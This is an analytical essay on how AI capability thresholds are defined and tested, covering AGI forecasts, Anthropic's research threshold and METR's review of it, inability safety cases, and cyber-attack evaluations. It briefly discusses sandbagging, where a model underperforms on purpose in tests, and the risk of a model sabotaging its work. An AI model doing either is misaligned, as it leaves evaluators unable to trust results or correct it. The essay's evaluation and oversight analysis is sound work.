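Readers mostly hear about only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends a combined estimate, which is 2073. That would stop people from choosing the date they prefer, but it also hides how much the answer depends on the question, which is the most informative result.

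### How the dates have aged

The gap appeared before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, in which 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years.

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier and the date for "all occupations" moved 48 years earlier. The dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved by an average of one year. A general impression of faster progress seems to have affected the two broad questions much more than the specific ones.

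Some of the concrete forecasts now look far too late. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by about 2050, but in November 2026 mathematicians were checking an AI-written proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey's milestone allowed no further human input, so the proof may not meet it exactly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, although they did better than superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

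The 2047 and 2116 dates are best read as what researchers thought in late 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

Newer panels word the milestone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050, slightly later than the date the 2023 survey gave for "every task". LEAP's definition leaves out all physical work and a tenth of other tasks, but it sets a higher human standard, so we can't tell from the two dates whether experts have become more cautious.

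By contrast, Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The report's policy is to grade a prediction against all of its conditions when it has several, which is impossible if nobody has written them down.

The wording of LEAP has also caused problems. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect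 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, and according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the new text refers to a scenario that "matches some of these claims", so the best match can be a scenario that is mostly wrong.

### "Most", "90%" and "any" in definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in how much work they cover and in which people the machine has to beat.

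| Definition | How much work | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Human workers, at lower cost |
| Survey of researchers, 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task |
| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks | The top 10% of experts, at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most economically valuable work" | Humans |
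| Google DeepMind's "competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult |
| A common informal definition | Any cognitive task | A human |

"Any cognitive task" is as strict a standard as Marcus's arbitrary kitchen if a critic may choose the task. A standard of 90% of tasks is much easier to test, provided that somebody lists the tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, used the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. If a system beat the median worker on 285 of 300 tasks drawn at random from that list, we could be 95% confident that its success rate on the whole list was above 90%.

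The similar phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't refer to a fixed list of tasks. "Most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a system might do 80% of tasks while those tasks account for only 40% of wages. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. If AI made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller share of the economy, and the work left to people would become a larger share. So if value is measured by prices at the time, AI could keep taking over tasks without ever doing most of the valuable work. The 2019 survey partly avoided this problem by comparing machines with people paid to do each task in 2019.

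A percentile sets how well a system must perform, but not on how many tasks. A system at the 99th percentile in half of all fields and one at the 50th percentile in every field could both arguably be called general. An employer who wants an exceptional chemist would prefer the first, while one who wants to replace a whole office would need something closer to the second.

Claims about "most" tasks can be useful when the domain is clear. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on text-based tasks from experienced workers. They project that by 2030 models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. That could come true even if every occupation still included something the models couldn't do.

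### A share of real projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that avoids the word "all" by reporting a success rate. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

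The earlier score already refuted the claim that AI can't do any paid freelance project. The later score supports the claim that an agent can do many, but not that it can do most, since the agent fell short on 58.7%. The share that at least one agent can do may be higher than 41.3%, because different agents may succeed on different projects.

We can't infer much from either score about when AI will manage all the projects. If the odds of success rose by the same factor over the next 13 months as they did over the last 13, the score would be about 95%, but agents could still be far from finishing any of the remaining projects. The index also covers only work that a client could hand over remotely as a separate project, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do the work of a surgeon or an electrician.

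An agent that can match freelancers on 41.3% of projects can't necessarily replace 41.3% of freelancers. If a freelancer does 20 projects a year and the agent has an independent 41.3% chance on each, its chance of matching all 20 is about one in 50 million. In practice, success is unlikely to be independent, because an agent that can design one logo can probably design another. A freelancer whose projects are all alike could therefore be replaced long before the index reaches 100%, while one whose work varies might keep a few projects that no agent can do.

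## Anthropic's research threshold: what it takes to deny that a model can replace a researcher

For eleven months, part of Anthropic's safety policy depended on whether a model could do all the varied work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stricter safeguards once a model has them. Under version 2.1, published in March 2025, a model would cross one threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Version 2.2 kept this threshold that May.

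Anthropic worried that a model which could do AI research might speed up the field so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to protect it with a security standard it already used for its best models and publish an argument that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers never intended. A second, higher threshold covered "dramatic acceleration" of AI development.

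### What "fully" requires

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls fully replacing a junior researcher "a very high threshold" and explains that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not be enough. Because of the word "fully", the claim that a model can do this is universal and covers every part of the job, including projects that last for weeks. The claim is false if junior researchers routinely do even one thing that the model can't. Anthropic had plenty of possible counterexamples, because Opus 4.6 had failed many real research tasks that the company thought a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

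The threshold concerns what a model is able to do, so denying that a model meets it means ruling out success with every set-up of prompts, tools and supporting software, including those nobody has built yet. A failure with today's tools shows only what the model can't do with those tools. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. It made the kernel 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup takes an expert about 40 hours, so anyone who saw only the standard result would have thought the model couldn't match a week of expert work.

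The policy also put the burden of proof on the claim that a model had not crossed a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. A lack of proof that a model had crossed one was not enough. This is sensible for a safety policy, because wrongly deciding that a model has crossed makes staff write an unnecessary report, while wrongly deciding that it hasn't leaves a safeguard missing when it is needed.

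### The tests run out

Anthropic had built automated tests to help make this case. The table shows some of the results for Opus 4.6.

| Task | Mark set by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 427× at best |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 66% |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
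| Carry out scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

A junior researcher should be able to do most of the scaled-down projects in these tests, so a model that can't do most of them isn't ready to replace one. But a model that can might still be bad at the rest of the job. Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests, they could no longer help show that it was below the threshold, and Anthropic said it would probably stop using them.

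The exact marks also had a weaker basis than their decimal places suggest. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the mark of 0.6 came from the judgement of the person who designed the tests. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604, but nobody thought it could replace a researcher either.

### Sixteen members of staff

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether three months of improvements to tools and supporting software had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own field. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

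Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers conflicted with a yes. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but also that it couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

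The survey also asked how much more productive the model made people. Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some hand-holding. But they found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was bad at changing its plans in response to new information.

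Anthropic had deliberately included people who weren't heavy users of the model. It acknowledged that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so asking only them could exaggerate what the model can do for everyone else. It also acknowledged that light users may not know what the model can do.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but described the case as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said it was in a "gray zone" and that models in the near future would very probably be able to cross the threshold. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, though the policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

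### METR's review

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed the automated research section of the February Risk Report. Anthropic gave it the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but finds that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

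METR's most damaging criticism is that the lowest answer people could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, which is not "very low", the survey result would still have been that none of them believed it. METR suggests adding an option below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and Anthropic told staff in the opening that it would use the results to help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have nudged people towards a low estimate. The follow-up could have had the same effect, because Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied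 a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured, so it classed the follow-up as a minor issue.

It also classed the sample size as minor. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and all had clearly answered "unlikely", up to 17% of staff could still disagree, according to the success-run formula at 95% confidence. The formula only limits how many staff might hold an opinion and doesn't measure whether the opinion is right.

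METR doubts that staff can judge this accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. That mistake makes AI look better than it is, so it would tend to exaggerate the risk. But METR is especially sceptical that people can estimate how much a model they have barely used could do with better tools, and they could easily underestimate that.

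The result of 0 out of 16 was also wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". METR (2026) lists this as a significant issue in its summary of the original review. As far as the two reviews show, Anthropic responded by preparing corrections. METR wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and clarify that the question had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. METR still found the evidence inadequate.

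METR agreed that the risk was low, but based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports, often weak evidence, is stronger here because so many people had the model and a strong motive to automate their work with it. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

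METR disclosed, as a limitation of the review, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication because the process was a pilot. Anthropic didn't veto it and made no redactions.

### When a quarter say yes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to how Anthropic used staff opinions about Opus 4.5. Anthropic counted its staff survey as support for finding the model below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt pointed out that the survey could still count as support if a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher. In his view, such a result would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could. He still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but mostly because of evidence from outside the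 system card.

A quarter of staff saying yes could mean two things. They might disagree about a single fact, in which case a quarter of the people best placed to know think the model has crossed the threshold. Or they might all be right about their own fields, in which case the model could already replace junior researchers in a quarter of those fields. If the threshold covers every field, the model would not strictly have crossed it in the second case, but that should not much reassure a company that could automate a quarter of its junior research jobs.

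For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no pass mark in advance, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many yeses across most or all fields. Five of the 16 first answers (31%) were some kind of yes. A majority rule would have placed the model below the threshold even if Anthropic had never followed up with those five respondents.

### Two years of progress in one

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold. The new threshold, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is whether a model could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The working test is whether the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

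Replacing a junior researcher therefore no longer triggers any requirement under this heading. Williams and Freund (2026), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new test is Anthropic's previous definition of its higher threshold, and that the company no longer commits to the written argument that the lower one required. Anthropic moved part of the old concern to a separate category for misaligned AI in sensitive positions, whose criteria it says some of its models already meet.

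The February Risk Report, published under the new policy, still used the survey about junior researchers. If a model can't replace the most junior person, it presumably can't replace the whole team. But the new threshold covers full automation "or" acceleration, so denying that a model meets it means denying both. METR objected that the report had argued only against full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. On acceleration, Anthropic's best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had "low confidence" in that estimate.

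The phrase about two years in one was also ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, but that people could have read it as doubling researchers' productivity. This mattered because the median staff member in the survey had already estimated that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. On the productivity reading, Anthropic's own evidence would have put the model at about the threshold on the day the policy came into force.

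Doubling productivity usually less than doubles the pace of research. Suppose half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI halves the time spent on everything else, the project takes 75% as long, so research goes only a third faster. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, sets out two ways to cross the research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and that automated research is a plausible cause. In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic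 efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Twice that rate would produce two years' gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, makes the second route harder. The rate must now also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose the record is a ninefold gain per year, and easy improvements are running out, so the gain would now be only threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because two threefold gains multiply to ninefold. That would be enough for version 3.1 if the trend could lead to further acceleration, but version 3.4 would require an 81-fold gain.

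Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may well stay steady. It adds that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change helps in practice because the company can measure the past rate of progress, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. But it means that AI could do most of the work behind each new model without crossing the threshold by this route, as long as the pace of progress didn't rise.

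| Wording | Evidence that a model has crossed | Evidence that it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automates a junior researcher's work (2.1 and 2.2) | It does the job for months in several teams with nobody filling the gaps | Routine junior tasks that it fails with the best available tools |
| Two years of progress in one (3.0), read as productivity | Controlled trials in which researchers get twice as much done | Trials that find a clearly smaller gain |
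| Two years of progress in one (3.0), read as pace | Capabilities improve at twice the 2018–2024 rate because of the model | Research without the model would be more than half as fast |
| Substitutes for all research staff (3.1 and 3.4) | It does all their work at up to five times the cost | Any researcher whose work it can't take over |
| Doubles the pace (3.1) | Progress at twice the estimated rate without AI, plausibly because of automated research | A good estimate that AI's contribution is smaller |
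| Doubles the pace (3.4) | The same, and also twice the fastest sustained rate before AI helped | Steady or slowing progress, however much AI contributes |

### The Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, and concluded in its system card that the threshold did not apply (Anthropic, 2026). The model had passed many of the company's most objective tests, so the remaining evidence was capability trends and staff reports, which Anthropic itself considers weak. The trends are noisy and show only what has already happened, and the reports are subjective and not necessarily reliable.

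The trend was no longer clear evidence of safety, because Mythos Preview had improved more than Anthropic would have expected from earlier models. The company concluded that the extra gains came from causes other than AI speeding up its research. That may be right, but the denial now depended on explaining an acceleration, whereas in February Anthropic had been able to say that it hadn't noticed one.

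Anthropic based the decision mainly on its staff's extensive use of the model, according to a passage from the card quoted in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis. The model did "not seem close" to being able to substitute for research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it. Daily use by hundreds of researchers could well be better evidence than any test, since it covers the actual job, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what its staff experienced.

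The next Risk Report came out in August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. That could mean 30% faster or 90% faster, and anyone applying a policy that depends on whether a model is far from the threshold needs to know which figure is closer.

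ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the new rating for automated research as "low", with noticeably less conviction than before. In February the rating had been "very low". The report also disclosed that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Asking a model to invent a method

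A more direct test of whether a model can substitute for research staff would be to ask it to invent something. For example, testers could ask for a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the model had not seen.

Repeated failure at such problems, despite a generous budget for experiments, would be good evidence that a model couldn't replace a whole research staff, because inventing new methods is part of the staff's job. It would be less relevant to the old threshold, since companies don't usually expect a new junior researcher to invent an important training method. It also wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research when a person has the ideas and the model does the rest.

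The comparison would put the model at a disadvantage, because the testers would choose a human method already known to work, while most researchers who look for a better training method presumably don't find one. To learn whether the model was worse than people, the testers would have to give the same problem and budget to human researchers who hadn't seen the answer. If only one in ten of them succeeded, a single failure by the model wouldn't show that it was worse. The testers should also check whether the model described its results accurately, because a company that let models run its experiments would depend on their reports to know what had worked.

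### Should the line be fixed in advance?

A precise threshold is useful because it can force a company to do something it would rather not do. If Anthropic sets the threshold before it builds the model, it can't easily change it once stopping becomes expensive. Williams and Freund worry about what the company gave up in version 3.0, which also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Breaking that promise would have attracted a lot of public attention, but publishing a report that admits to a high risk and then releasing the model anyway probably would not.

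They are also concerned that Anthropic still assesses itself. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. "Highly capable" has the same definition as the research threshold, so if Anthropic decides that no model has crossed the threshold, no outside review is required. METR's review was a voluntary pilot. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to ask for a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't ask for one of the August report.

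Anthropic justifies relying more on judgement by arguing that the old thresholds were less precise than they looked. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that they were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluating models couldn't settle whether a model had crossed them. A Risk Report can discuss the model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining doubts together. Williams and Freund give another of the company's reasons, that a threshold with burdensome consequences gives a developer an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed it. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they prefer an honest account of the company's constraints to promises it wouldn't keep.

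The case of Opus 4.6 supports both sides to some extent. "Fully automate" was a definite phrase, but Anthropic had no agreed way to measure it, so the decision came down to judgement. On the other hand, the flaws METR found were mostly in the procedure, and Anthropic could set a procedure in advance without a perfect definition. It could publish the questions before it has the model, allow answers below 1%, choose the respondents by a stated rule and report their first answers alongside any later ones. The system card for Opus 4.6 reported the first answers, but the February Risk Report gave only the final result.

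A developer can also avoid much of the argument over whether a model has crossed the threshold by applying the safeguard before it is sure, as Anthropic did when it published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. If the company had been wrong about the threshold, the public would still have had the report. This works well when the safeguard is a document, but acting early is far more burdensome when the safeguard is a long pause or security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. The developer then again has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

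## Cyber capability: arguing that a model cannot do something

Anthropic's old threshold covered a researcher's whole job, so a routine task that the model kept failing was strong evidence that it hadn't reached the threshold. Showing that a model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack is harder, because a user with better tools or more patience might succeed where another failed.

When a developer argues that a model cannot do something, researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer claims that the system cannot cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". An inability argument is a kind of safety case, a method that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. A standard definition of a safety case, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires evidence that a system is "safe for a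 given application in a given operating environment".

If u stands for a user, e for the tools and effort that user can bring, and h for a harmful result, the claim is

∀u ∀e ∀h ¬Gets(u, e, h),

where "gets" means getting a result that the user couldn't have got without the model. As with Anthropic's old threshold, the tools include ones that nobody has built yet.

The developer has to specify which users and how much effort the claim covers. It may reasonably limit the claim to criminals with a few thousand dollars to spend, but then it can't use the argument to reassure people about a foreign intelligence service.

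### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks a capability, using cyberattacks as the example. They start with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, then replace it with narrower and narrower claims, adding an assumption at each step, until they reach a test result.

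| Step | What the developer argues | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All risks to cyber risk | The risk in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is acceptable | The list of areas is complete, and acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one |
| Cyber risk to familiar attacks | The model can't help much with known kinds of attack, and monitoring will catch new kinds | Somebody notices a new kind in time and is willing to withdraw the model |
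| Familiar attacks to risk models | The model can't help in the easiest harmful scenarios | A model that can't help in these can't help in harder ones |
| Risk models to proxy tasks | The model fails exercises that resemble the scenarios | Failing the exercises means failing in real attacks |
| Proxy tasks to test conditions | The testers tried the model alone and with human help | No other way of using it would work much better |
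| Test conditions to results | The model scored below a set mark | The testers got the best out of it |

A risk model here is a combination of attacker, method and target. In the main example, somebody with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model doesn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. Testers would ideally set the pass mark by giving the same challenges to people at both skill levels, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

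Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave some generalisations unsupported. They assume that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the exercises and every important reason why a test might understate what the model can do. They also divide attacks into familiar and novel ones. These two groups cover all attacks by definition, but the novel group includes every attack nobody has thought of, and nobody can test for those in advance. In 2024 they could add that earlier language models hadn't led to any novel attacks.

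It is also doubtful that a model which fails easy scenarios will fail hard ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing this OpenAI model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did about equally well at all three levels (14%, 15% and 17%). Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the results give little support to the assumption that failure on easier challenges predicts failure on harder ones.

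The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If six steps each had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have about a 74% chance of being sound. If a step failed, the model could still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

### An attacker needs only one success

A lucky success doesn't establish an ability, as Kenny's darts player shows, but one is enough for an attacker to steal a company's data, and the attacker will usually know when an attempt has worked. The relevant figure is therefore pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, pass@100 is 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

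To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, the chance per attempt has to be below about 0.05%. By the success-run formula, a tester would need around 5,800 failed attempts in a row to show this at 95% confidence. At $168 per attempt on a simulated company network, the test would cost nearly $1 million.

Retrying helps less if the model lacks some necessary skill, because then every attempt fails for the same reason. Defenders can also notice a failed attempt and block the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. The attacker then has only a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of ever getting in. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can move on to the next one, and with 100 similar targets they would almost certainly break into at least one.

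### Twelve failures or twelve successes

In November 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The model broke in on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours.

A tester who stopped every attempt after five hours would have recorded 12 failures. By the success-run formula, 12 failures out of 12 mean a success rate of at most 22%, at 95% confidence, while 12 successes out of 12 mean a rate of at least 78%. Both calculations would be correct, but the first would apply only to five-hour attempts, and an attacker can let the model run longer.

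Token limits also matter. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. The institute had used a limit of 2.5 million for an earlier estimate of models' cyber abilities, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that limit, at least half of the 12 runs would have ended with less than 4% of the tokens they actually used, though the model might have used tokens more sparingly if it had known about the limit.

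Better tools can make as much difference as more time. Goemans and colleagues write that web browsers, supporting software and extra training can "dramatically" improve a model's results, but they give no figures. Outside cybersecurity, experimental software more than doubled the speedup that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on Anthropic's kernel test. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 0.3% to 30% when it worked as an agent, though on a smaller set of puzzles.

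A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while the first version completed it in three of ten. This is weaker evidence about elicitation, because Anthropic had changed the model itself, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers continue until further effort brings diminishing returns and no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. This rule can still mislead testers, as it nearly did with KataGo, whose adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it began to win. Some attackers also have resources that testers lack. For example, a government may keep a private collection of software flaws and could use it to train a model further.

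A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. Training the model on examples of success should expose much of the sandbagging, but the training can fail to do so if the examples are poor.

### How large a safety margin?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tries to avoid underestimating a model. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the highest settings and the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that would let anyone run or retrain it), the tests should also include extra training. The company still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

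Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough that a later improvement won't take the model straight to a dangerous level. Google DeepMind similarly uses alert thresholds, which a model should trigger before it reaches the dangerous level.

Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. A margin that allowed for a doubling would not quite have covered Opus 4.6's improvement with the experimental software, and its puzzle score changed about a hundredfold. Scores near zero are especially hard to interpret, because a model that lacks one tool can look the same as a model that lacks every relevant skill. A very large margin avoids this problem, but it leads developers to restrict harmless models that are useful to network defenders.

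### "All severity levels" and "many" systems

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical", the higher one. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and requires them even during development for a "Critical" one.

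A model can reach "Critical" in two ways. The first is to find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits for them "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the people responsible for the software don't yet know about. The exploits must be "of all severity levels" and cover "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to work out new attack strategies and carry them out "end-to-end" against "hardened targets", when the user has supplied nothing more than a broad aim. OpenAI repeated this definition in 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra.

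| Phrase | A demanding reading | A lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| "All severity levels" | Flaws of every level in each system | At least one flaw of each level somewhere |
| "Many" | Most systems of the kind | A few dozen |
| "Hardened" | Experts defend it around the clock | It follows standard security practice |
| "Real-world critical systems" | Working power stations and hospitals | The software they commonly use |
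| "Without human intervention" | Nobody sets up the model's tools | Nobody helps once the attack starts |

"All" applies here to levels of severity, not to flaws, so a model can miss most of the flaws in a system and still qualify. Taken literally, the phrase would also exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, because it hadn't found any minor ones. OpenAI can hardly have intended that. Its description of the danger includes attacks on "all software", but a model can be rated Critical without being able to carry those out.

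"Many" could refer to a number or a share. Forty systems are most of a group of 50 but very few out of 10,000. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the model has to succeed on each system. One success in a hundred attempts may be enough for an attacker who can retry, but a test with five attempts per system would probably show no successes at that rate.

The second route uses a bare plural, "hardened targets", with no "all" or "many", so it doesn't specify how many targets the model has to defeat. It doesn't mention the real world either, so a simulated network can arguably count. These omissions make it much easier to confirm than the first route. Because OpenAI joined the two with "or", confirming one is enough to show that a model is Critical, but a developer who denies that has to rule out both.

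Google DeepMind's threshold puts more weight on the people who use the model. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model that never completes an attack alone could cross this threshold by making human attackers much more productive. To argue that a model has not crossed it, Google DeepMind would need evidence about what attackers achieve with and without the model, which tests of the model working alone can't provide. The threshold avoids the problems with "many", but "severe" and "enough" are also matters of degree.

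### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a simulated network representing a company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but didn't plant one in this network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further help.

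| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

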